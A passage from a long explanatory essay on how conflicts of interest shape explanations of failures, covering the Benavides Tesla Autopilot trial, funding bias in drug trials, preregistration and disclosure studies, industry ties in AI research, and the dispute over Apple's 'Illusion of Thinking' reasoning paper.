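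McGee's inattention and Autopilot's design could both have been but-for causes, just as Huang's inattention and Autopilot's steering were at Mountain View. These accounts therefore conflict mainly over Tesla's claim of a "sole" cause.

Tesla's interest had also reversed, because a carmaker benefits from describing its car as capable before a sale and as limited after a crash. In 2016 Elon Musk said that radar would let Teslas brake for anything dense in their path, even "an alien spaceship", and that this probably worked better with Autopilot on. In court, Tesla said that the car's emergency braking was designed only for a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Bloom let the jury hear Musk's statements because one of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The statements are less informative about McGee, who said that Musk had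 not influenced his decision to buy the car.

### The challenge to the plaintiffs' experts

The plaintiffs' two experts were Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, and Mary Cummings, who specializes in the safety of autonomous systems. Musk had publicly accused Cummings of bias against Tesla in 2021, when the federal road safety regulator hired her as an adviser. But Tesla did not dispute either expert's qualifications, and the arguments Bloom describes were about their reasoning, not their possible bias. Bloom did consider some of Cummings's remarks during pretrial questioning inflammatory, though, and barred her from repeating them.

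Bloom ruled on each opinion separately:

| Opinion | Support offered | Could the jury hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moore: Autopilot monitored drivers poorly | The car's logs; conversations with Tesla owners | Yes |
| Moore: Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Tesla's manual; other makers' systems | Yes |
| Moore: the car should have warned McGee or braked | The car's logs and video | Yes |
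| Moore: Tesla gave owners too little training | No account of what training would have helped | No |
| Moore: unfinished "beta" software created a significant risk | No account of the added risk | No |
| Cummings: similar criticisms of monitoring, roads, warnings and training | NTSB findings; McGee's testimony; Tesla's experts | Yes |

The two exclusions follow directly from *Joiner*. When asked about the beta software, Moore had said his opinion "speaks for itself". Cummings could testify about training because she gave reasons: McGee had received no training, he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and Tesla's experts conceded that drivers learned mostly by trial and error. Cummings had weaker evidence that the name "Autopilot" confused people. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%) thought the car could drive itself.

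Moore's opinion about monitoring was harder to assess because it depended on what McGee would have done in a car with stricter monitoring. Over three months, the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. Each lockout ended when he next parked, so he would pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and carry on. On the night of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout. Moore argued that a week-long suspension would have prevented the crash.

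Tesla objected that week-long suspensions would have changed the timing of every earlier lockout, so nobody could know whether McGee would have had Autopilot that night. Bloom found this persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. The objection weakens Moore's opinion less than it might seem to, because McGee made the long commute two or three times a week and averaged about one lockout per trip. He would have made most of his trips without Autopilot unless he had changed his habits to avoid suspension, in which case he would have been paying more attention.

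The weaker step is the inference that McGee would not have crashed without Autopilot. Both experts conceded that he might have been on his phone and crashed even without it, and other drivers had run that stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings had no study showing that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, which did not bind Bloom, Autopilot would have had to more than double the risk of a crash like this one. An increase that large is plausible, because a driver who has to steer can't look at the floor for long without drifting out of the lane, but neither expert had measured Autopilot's effect on the risk.

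Moore cited what he called an "empirical study" to show that suspensions change behavior. The study consisted of conversations with Tesla owners, and according to Tesla he had recorded no names or dates. Bloom agreed that this was hardly a study, but ruled that an engineer may rely on experience. The conversations would do badly on Daubert's four questions, since nobody could check them or estimate their error rate.

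Tesla's later introduction of a seven-day suspension was better evidence, because Bloom doubted that the company had made the change without considering the safety benefit. This resembles a statement against interest, although companies also change products to satisfy regulators. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs as proof of fault, because that would discourage companies from making them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*, a second pretrial ruling by Bloom, allowed evidence of Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall only to show that the changes were feasible.

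Tesla later complained that the experts' testimony was speculation, and cited the drafting committee's 2023 warning against treating flaws in an expert's method as questions of weight. In her section on the experts, Bloom instead cited the committee's notes from 2000, and she repeatedly left gaps in the experts' reasoning to the jury. Tesla's objection is fair against the undocumented conversations, but weaker against the opinions that rested on logs, the manual and earlier NTSB findings. Those findings would also fare well under Kozinski's test, because the agency had criticized Tesla's driver monitoring before the crash.

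### Detection, braking and Tesla's tests

The plaintiffs' claim that a warning could have helped is easy to check roughly. According to Cummings, the car's video showed that it had detected the stop sign from 61 meters away. Tesla's reconstruction put the Tahoe about 42 meters beyond the sign, so the car was about 103 meters from the Tahoe when it detected the sign. At 62 mph, or 27.7 meters per second, it would cover that distance in about 3.7 seconds.

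An alarm at that moment could have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. If McGee had taken 1.5 seconds to brake, the car would have covered 42 of the remaining 103 meters before it began to slow. Braking at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set, takes another 55 meters, so the car would have stopped about 6 meters short. If McGee had needed two seconds, which seems quite possible for a man reaching for the floor, the car would have hit the Tahoe at about 23 mph instead of 62.

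It doesn't follow that a car built in 2019 should have given one. As in Tempe, the software had detected something it was not designed to act on. Moore himself stopped short of saying that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, addressed this by testing three other 2019 cars: a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo. In the first set of tests, the cars approached the back of a dummy car in the same lane, in daylight and at 25 mph. In the second, they approached the side of a target at night, at about 60 mph. The third set also reproduced the junction, with the flashing light, the signs and a black Tahoe.

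Bloom excluded the first set because the conditions differed too much from those of the crash, and admitted the other two. Her reason makes sense if the tests were re-enactments, but the daylight tests could have served as a scientific control. If a car fails to brake at night, the tester needs to show that its emergency braking was working.

Harrington had also left the cars' driver-assistance systems off. This was a fair comparison only if McGee had overridden Autopilot, which was one of the main facts in dispute. Bloom planned to tell the jury that Harrington had chosen to leave the systems off. Testing three cars also can't prove that no car would have stopped, even if these were among the most advanced available.

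Even so, Harrington's tests were more useful than Mobileye's demonstration after the Uber crash. They addressed the point in dispute. The plaintiffs also had his methods in advance and could challenge them in front of the people deciding the case.

### The data that Tesla said it lacked

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a record of it, including video. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have this record. A specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla acknowledged having had a copy.

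The plaintiffs said Tesla had hidden the record because it knew it was at fault. Tesla denied any cover-up and said Bloom had found before the trial that Tesla had not acted in bad faith and that the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice. The plaintiffs nevertheless called three witnesses solely to testify about the data. Near the end of the trial, Bloom ruled that the issue was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects.

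Cummings later told reporters that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a "cover up" of data. Tesla quoted this in its motion as evidence that the jury had been misled, though Cummings was guessing at the jurors' reasons. According to Electrek, Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case.

Missing data counts against a company only if the company is more likely to withhold data when it is at fault. A company that loses records carelessly might lose helpful and harmful ones equally often, in which case the loss wouldn't be evidence of the cause. Deliberate concealment is more informative, but once someone recovers the record, its contents matter much more than the company's reasons for hiding it. The jurors could see what the car had detected without inferring it from Tesla's behavior. The episode does, however, damage Tesla's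 credibility when it says that other records don't exist.

It also shows how much depended on the plaintiffs' resources. They needed the wrecked car's computer, a specialist who could read it, and lawyers willing to pursue the case for more than four years. Without these, the jury might have decided the case on whatever data Tesla had found convenient to locate. (The European Union's new product liability rules let courts presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence.)

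### The verdict and the appeal

The jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation for the victims and their families came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

The 33% is the share of the blame that the jurors assigned to Tesla after finding it liable. It is not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash, because the jurors could hold Tesla liable only if they thought it more likely than not that a defect or an inadequate warning had been a substantial factor. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the crash each cause produced. If both were but-for causes, removing either one would have prevented the whole crash.

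The verdict doesn't establish which criticism of Autopilot was correct. The jury heard four: the lack of road restrictions, the weak monitoring of drivers, the lack of a warning or braking, and the inadequate instructions to drivers. Tesla pointed out that nobody could tell which of them the jury had accepted, and argued that it deserved a new trial if the evidence for any one was insufficient. An engineer trying to prevent the next crash would learn much more from an NTSB report, but the NTSB had not investigated this crash.

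Bloom upheld the judgment on February 20, 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Other interested parties backed Tesla that July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) announced that it and allied groups were urging the court to throw out the verdict. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* lists an insurers' association among these groups on its cover, and insurers often pay when manufacturers lose such cases.

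The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) quotes a lawyer who said that the jury had found McGee "primarily responsible" and that the punitive damages had no legal basis. The first statement is correct, but a second party can still be at fault when one is primarily responsible. Whether Tesla's share of the fault justified $200 million in punitive damages is a separate question from what caused the crash. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

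### Cross-examination and its limits

The lawsuit exposed a lot of weak reasoning on both sides, because witnesses under oath had to answer direct questions about awkward facts that a press statement could have omitted. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that they could not know what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Tesla had to defend its choice of test conditions, and its experts admitted that the company could have limited Autopilot to suitable roads.

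Questioning can also produce evidence in an expert's favor. According to Tesla, Moore volunteered at trial that he drives a Model S and considers it the best car he has ever had. This suggests that he had no general grudge against the company, but it doesn't make his opinions about Autopilot more reliable.

Cross-examination works only if someone notices the flaw and the jurors understand it. The psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested this in 2008 by giving mock jurors written trials in which the quality of an expert's research varied. Adding an opposing expert made the jurors more skeptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling good research from bad, even when the opposing expert explained the flaws. Real jurors hear live testimony and deliberate together, which may help. But if jurors discount both experts equally, a company with a bad explanation can benefit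 by hiring an expert to dispute a good one.

Bloom's orders include several measures meant to protect jurors from such mistakes. She let Moore and Cummings address similar topics because their expertise differed, but noted the risk that jurors would settle disputes by "counting heads". The two sides also agreed not to describe the doctors Tesla had hired to examine Angulo as "independent".

The judge excluded Robert Sumwalt, the former NTSB chairman. He would have testified that Tesla had not responded to the agency's safety recommendations, but NTSB rules barred that testimony, and the plaintiffs could prove the point in other ways. He would also have testified that Musk had once hung up on him, which might have made jurors dislike Musk but had no bearing on why McGee's car hit the Tahoe.

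### When a machine is the expert

Existing rules can stop an expert from simply passing on a computer's conclusions. Tesla's neuropsychologist, Barry Crown, gave Angulo a standard personality test and copied the software's interpretation into his report, including its description of Angulo as "skillful in exploiting the goodwill of others". Crown admitted that this section was "just a printout from the computer" and that he had no other basis for it. Bloom excluded the section because Crown had done no analysis of his own and had not checked whether the results were valid.

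The rules are less clear when nobody testifies as the expert. A company might ask an AI system to read the logs of a failure, then offer the output as evidence through an employee who only ran the program. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold such machine-generated evidence to the requirements of Rule 702 if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a human expert. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

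The drafting committee published the proposal in August 2025, over the Justice Department's dissent, and took comments until February 16, 2026. The rule needs approval from the Judicial Conference, which oversees the federal courts' administration, and from the Supreme Court. Congress can block it, and it cannot take effect before December 2027.

One objection is that the rule might encourage parties to offer machine conclusions without an expert, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. Another is that it will be hard to decide what the rule covers. A log of how far McGee pressed the accelerator looks like the output of a simple instrument. The labels on the car's video came from software that interprets images, but the plaintiffs used them to show what the car had registered, and even a wrong label would show that. An AI's conclusion that "the driver caused the crash" is different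 because it has value as evidence only if the AI is right.

Under the rule, judges would have good reason to ask for an error rate for that kind of conclusion. The AI tools tested on Who&When found the decisive step in fewer than half of the failures, so a judge could reasonably ask why a jury should hear such a tool's conclusions. Newer systems may do much better, but the party offering one would have to show it. The other side should also be able to repeat the analysis with the client's name changed, and to tell the jury if the AI then attributes the failure to someone else.

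## Drug trials paid for by manufacturers: what conflicts of interest do to findings

The jurors in *Benavides* could learn what each side had paid its experts, but they couldn't measure how the payments had affected the experts' conclusions. Medical researchers have a better chance of measuring such effects because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, while governments and universities pay for others. Researchers can compare how often each group of trials favors the drug. Company-funded trials do so more often, a pattern researchers call the funding effect. Adversarial allegiance may contribute to it, but a sponsor can also choose the question, design the trial and decide what to publish.

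### How big the funding effect is

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) provides the standard estimate. This review for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies paid for by manufacturers with those paid for by others. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

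If 50 of every 100 independent trials favor a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials favor it. The formula from the Bendectin litigation gives the excess as (1.27 − 1) / 1.27, or 21% of the favorable sponsored results. If the sponsor's influence explains the whole gap, about one in five of those results would otherwise have been unfavorable. That justifies some caution, but throwing out every sponsored result would lose a lot of good evidence.

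The sponsor's influence may not explain the whole gap. Companies may save their money for drugs they expect to succeed, while public funders may prefer questions that are still open. Sponsors aren't assigned to drugs at random, as experts were assigned to sides in Murrie's study. But the review also found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83). Better drugs can't easily account for this, because a good drug improves the results without giving anyone a reason to write conclusions that go beyond them.

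Lundh and colleagues also compared the two groups on the usual quality checks, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random and accounted for those who dropped out. They found no difference, except that sponsored studies more often reported adequate blinding, meaning that patients or researchers did not know who was getting which treatment. So the bias, if it is bias, comes from something these checks don't detect. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* shows a similar pattern in a small set of reviews on whether diet drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener makers had favorable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias.

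The Cochrane search ended in 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) covers newer trials. In that study, 92% of trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Both rates are high partly because successful trials attract citations. Surprisingly, trials with a published full protocol (the plan for the study) favored the sponsor about as often as trials without one.

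### Choosing the comparison

According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the Cochrane reviewers listed several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question, designs and runs the study, analyzes the data, and describes the results.

The choice of what to compare a drug with is an important design decision. A company can test its drug against a placebo when a good treatment already exists, or against a rival's drug at too low a dose, and still report every number correctly. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that about 90% favored the sponsor's drug. Different sponsors had tested the same drugs against each other, so some of the findings contradicted one another.

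A replay of an AI failure involves the same decision. In the deleted-database example, the vendor might rerun the task with a perfectly worded instruction and find that the customers' records survive. The customer might keep the original instruction, switch to a competitor's model, and find that the records survive then too. Both replays are honest and identify a but-for cause, but each party has changed only the factor the other controlled. A reader should ask for both replays, with realistic substitutes, meaning an instruction an ordinary engineer would have written and a model on sale at the time.

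*Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of tools for diagnosing fungal infections, points out that developers who test their own product measure it at its "expert-user ceiling". They know how to prepare the samples and read the output, so they avoid errors that ordinary clinicians would make. A vendor's engineers have the same advantage when they replay a customer's failure. If they succeed where the customer failed, they may wrongly conclude that the customer was careless, when the product was hard to use.

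### Missing trials and switched outcomes

Selective publication is hard to study because there is usually no list of the unpublished trials. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for drugs sold in the United States, because companies must register with it, in advance, every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. They must also submit the results, analyzed with the methods they had planned.

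Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They then looked for each trial in the medical journals:

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
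| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared successful, while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). The drugs still beat the placebo on average, but their effect looked 32% larger in the published articles than in the FDA's data.

Outcome switching accounts for all 11 trials in the table that changed from failures into successes. Each had failed on its planned main outcome, but the article presented a different, positive result as the main one. Nine of the articles left out the planned result.

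The table also shows how much a reader could have learned from whether and how a trial was published. Successful trials were published as positive 97% of the time and unsuccessful ones 31% of the time, so a positive article had a likelihood ratio of only about 3.2 in favor of real success. Non-publication was more informative, with a ratio of about 23 in favor of failure, because 61% of unsuccessful trials went unpublished, compared with 3% of successful ones. But readers could use this evidence only if they knew the trial had taken place.

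Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The answer matters for deciding whom to blame, but the trials' absence misled doctors either way.

Outcome switching could also occur in an AI company's report. A vendor might test whether customers' records survive when the instruction is corrected, find that they don't, and report instead that the agent displayed a warning in 95% of the runs. Tesla did something similar after the Mountain View crash. When asked why one car had hit a barrier, it gave a death rate for all its cars.

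Unpublished replays correspond to the 22 missing trials. If a vendor announces a test of an explanation and never mentions the test again, customers should doubt that explanation more. But they shouldn't apply a ratio anywhere near 23, because companies also stay silent when their lawyers advise it.

Publication has improved since those trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. They exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. But for one of the drugs, vilazodone, journals had published only two trials, both successful, while the FDA knew of seven, of which two were successful.

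### Registering tests in advance

Preregistration means filing a public plan for a study before doing it, including the main outcome, so that others can notice if the researchers change that outcome or never report it. The most striking figures in its favor come from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward.

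Researchers had preregistered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those benefits as the main result, roughly half of the later trials could have looked successful, which is close to the rate among the earlier trials.

This is suggestive, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of preregistration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this and consider several other explanations. Tougher comparison treatments are unlikely to be the reason, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

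Their tables also show that in 16 of the earlier trials, the main outcome was something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is easier to improve than a patient's chance of dying. Only four of the later trials used such a measure. But this change can't explain the whole decline either, because successes also fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events.

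Comparisons of registered and unregistered studies are less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favored the drug as often as unregistered ones. One possible reason is that researchers had chosen to register early those trials they expected to succeed. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies reported positive results no less often than other studies, though they had larger samples.

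The antidepressant trials help explain why registration can fail. Their sponsors had registered them with the FDA in advance. The switched outcomes did not mislead the FDA, but they did mislead doctors, who read the journals rather than the FDA's files. Registration helps only if somebody compares the published report with the plan and tells the people who rely on the report about any differences.

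A company can preregister a replay of an AI failure. Before running it, the company would give an outside body a plan stating which factor it will change, what it will substitute, how many runs it will do, and which result would count against its explanation. The number of runs matters because a company free to stop at any time may stop before a rare failure has had a fair chance to recur. The outside body would publish the plan and, after a deadline, either the result or a note that the company did not supply one.

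This would do little about evidence the company had already seen. By the time it writes a plan, its engineers may have run the replay informally and know the result. Access to the system's logs would help, since they might show the earlier runs.

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure is easier than preregistration and much more common. Its supporters hope that people who know about a conflict will discount the advice by about the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), in an experiment with jars of coins.

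The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely before writing down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and earned more if they guessed its value accurately. In one version, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and the researchers told estimators this in only one of the two.

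The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the advisers' behavior. Some may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount what they wrote. Others may have felt it was fair to mislead estimators who had received a warning.

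A simpler explanation for the estimators' failure is that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In his doctoral thesis, Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected their answers. Warning them that the suggestion came from somebody who wanted an artificially high answer made no significant difference.

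Researchers have replicated the finding that disclosure makes advice more biased, but in some settings advisers became more careful instead. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Reputation may also matter. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) studied coin-jar advisers who had to compete for clients, and suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary in such markets. An AI vendor is in that position only if its customers eventually find out whether its explanations were true.

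When an AI company explains its own product's failure, everybody already knows it has a stake, so a formal disclosure adds little. Disclosure is more useful from people whose interests are hidden, such as an academic who comments on the failure and used to consult for the company. Homeland Security Secretary Mullin would not name the source of his theory about the November outages, so listeners could not tell which explanation would benefit that source.

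### The case against discounting

In a 1993 essay in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman called the growing concern with conflicts of interest a "new McCarthyism in science". He argued that readers should judge a study on its merits, and that labeling researchers by their funding invites people to dismiss work without finding anything wrong with it. Money is also only one source of bias, since a scientist may care more about defending a favorite theory than about a consulting fee.

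Rothman was right that an argument isn't wrong because of who funded it, but readers can judge a study on its merits only if they can see them. The articles on the antidepressant trials looked sound because readers didn't know what was missing. Funding is useful evidence about the parts of a study that readers can't check, and it should matter less when they can check more of the study. If a vendor released its logs, all of its replays and a working copy of the model, its interest would hardly matter, since anybody could repeat the analysis.

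Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found in 2012 that doctors did not adjust in this way. They sent summaries of invented drug trials to American internists, 269 of whom replied, and varied the quality of each trial and its stated source of funding. The doctors recognized good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in rigorous trials. But they were less willing to prescribe a drug if industry had funded its trial than if the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had, with an odds ratio of 0.52. A doctor with a 50% chance of prescribing a drug after an NIH-funded trial would have a 34% chance after an industry-funded one. Industry funding reduced doctors' willingness to prescribe about as much for rigorous trials as for weak ones.

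This discount looks too large. The drop from 50% to 34% is about a third, while the Cochrane figure puts one in five favorable results in doubt, though the two numbers measure different things. The discount also gives companies less reason to pay for better trials if they expect the same suspicion whatever the trial's quality.

Still, the doctors' reaction is easier to defend than it first appears. All 74 antidepressant trials were randomized and double-blind, so they would have looked rigorous in a summary, but a doctor reading about one excellent trial can't tell whether there were four others that nobody published. The doctors would have done better to ask for the full list of trials and remove most of the penalty if the company supplied it.

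The term "industry-funded" also covers very different arrangements. In Kaplan and Irvin's study, 23 of the 25 later trials received some funding or free drugs from companies, yet nearly all failed to find a benefit. A company that supplies pills for a government trial has much less influence over the result than one that designs the trial and writes the article.

### Exxon's research on juries

In June 2008 the US Supreme Court went further than the doctors had and gave no weight to a body of research that an interested party had helped to fund. Exxon faced $2.5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and it had helped to pay for experiments in which many mock juries considered the same case and awarded very different amounts. *Souter Causes Stir With Footnote in 'Exxon' Case* (Mauro, 2008) reports that two groups cited these studies in their briefs without telling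 the Court who had funded them. One was the Washington Legal Foundation, which later supported Tesla's appeal in *Benavides*.

In a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, Justice David Souter listed the studies and wrote that because of Exxon's funding, "we decline to rely on it." The Court still agreed with Exxon that punitive damages were too unpredictable, and overturned the award. It relied instead on records of real trials, in which the median punitive award was 0.62 times the compensation but the mean was 2.90 times, because a few awards were very large.

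Richard Hasen, a law professor, objected to Souter's decision not to rely on the research, which Hasen considered excellent. In a post quoted in Horvitz & Levy's *The Exxon Valdez Decision* (2008), he argued that litigants sometimes have to fund a study because nobody else has done one. Courts accept paid research from experts who face cross-examination, so he saw no reason to reject it when it has been peer reviewed and its funding disclosed. Cass Sunstein, who had worked on some of the studies, disagreed and told Mauro that Souter was "right not to rely on work partly funded by a party".

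The stronger argument for the Court's caution is that funding can affect which studies exist. Jeffrey Fisher, who represented the Alaskan fishermen suing Exxon, said the company had set out to "seed the academic literature" after the original verdict in 1994. Exxon's lawyer replied that it had wanted good research and had not stopped anybody from writing freely. Both could be right. Sunstein said he had received only travel expenses and had kept editorial control, but a company can shape the literature without influencing any researcher, by choosing whose work to support.

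The Court lost little by refusing to rely on the studies because it had independent data that pointed the same way. Someone investigating an AI failure often has no such alternative, since the maker holds the logs. Refusing to consider any of the maker's evidence could leave the investigator with little except guesses. Hasen's conditions are a better starting point in such cases, but the company should also have to list every study or test it paid for on the question, including those it never published.

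### Industry ties in research on AI and social media

Many of the academics who might be asked to check a technology company's explanation have ties to the industry. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. It found that 27.65% of the papers, and more than a third of those from 2024, had at least one author who worked in industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry-funded AI papers increasingly cite other industry-funded papers.

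Papers list an author's employer but often omit past funding. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for undisclosed ties in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted a tie if an author had received funding from, worked for or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by the journal's rules, which was three to five years.

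Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified them from only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. About a third of the academic editors also had one, and none of the papers disclosed an editor's tie. The researchers estimate that only one paper in five was free of industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. This estimate is less certain because most reviewers are anonymous and it relies on the few whose names the journals published.

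These numbers count ties and don't measure bias. The definition is broad, since funding from Google counts even if the paper is about Facebook. But the search probably missed many ties. When the researchers checked editors' résumés, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers' own disclosure statement is unusually thorough and even mentions conference accommodation that Google and Meta had paid for.

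The study did find that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether funding changed what researchers studied or companies chose researchers who already studied users' behavior. Either way, there would be more published evidence about users' mistakes than about faults in the product. That puts a plaintiff at a disadvantage before any failure happens, because showing that a design caused harm in one instance usually requires research showing that such a design can cause harm.

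## Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper: a rival's explanation that anyone could test

Who paid for a study matters less when readers can repeat it. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published an explanation of why other companies' AI models failed at puzzles, and anyone with access to the models could rerun much of the work. Within about a week, critics had found serious faults in Apple's test, and others had found them in the best-known reply.

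### Puzzles of rising difficulty

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Researchers usually measure such models on math and coding problems, but a model may have seen similar problems in training. The Apple team chose four puzzles that it could make larger without changing the rules:

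- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. There is one spare peg.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a line by sliding and jumping forward.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
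- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The main tests used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini, and DeepSeek's R1. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing they mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the point of collapse the models also wrote less reasoning, even though most had plenty of room left. Adding a solution method to the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

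### Apple's stake in the answer

Apple published the paper just before its annual developer conference, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025). Apple had no comparable reasoning model on sale, and that March it had postponed a promised upgrade to its assistant, Siri. If reasoning models had a basic flaw, Apple's lag would look less serious. Its rivals had the opposite interest. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) noted that the industry was counting on these models to lead to superintelligence.

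Apple also had some interest in a rival's model doing well, because Siri could already pass questions to ChatGPT. The researchers had a technical reason to concentrate on Claude and DeepSeek, because outsiders could read those models' reasoning but not that of OpenAI's models. Shojaee did the work as an intern. Several of the others had written an earlier paper on the limits of language models in mathematics, so they may have cared more about defending their own view than about Apple's sales.

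The paper also suited Gary Marcus, who wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that it strengthened his long-standing critique.

### A reply that began as a joke

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), was dated June 10. "C. Opus" was Claude Opus 4, an AI model from Anthropic, which also made one of the models Apple had criticized. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. A reader who distrusted Apple's motives therefore had similar reason to distrust the reply.

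Its best argument was that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. Apple had used a boat for three people, which can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. With six pairs, there are 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, which makes 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements. Anyone can write a short program that follows every legal crossing from the starting position and confirms that no sequence of crossings gets everyone across.

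Apple removed these puzzles from a later version of the paper. In an appendix answering critics, Shojaee and colleagues write that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, where it needs a boat that holds four. They don't say outright that the puzzles they used were unsolvable.

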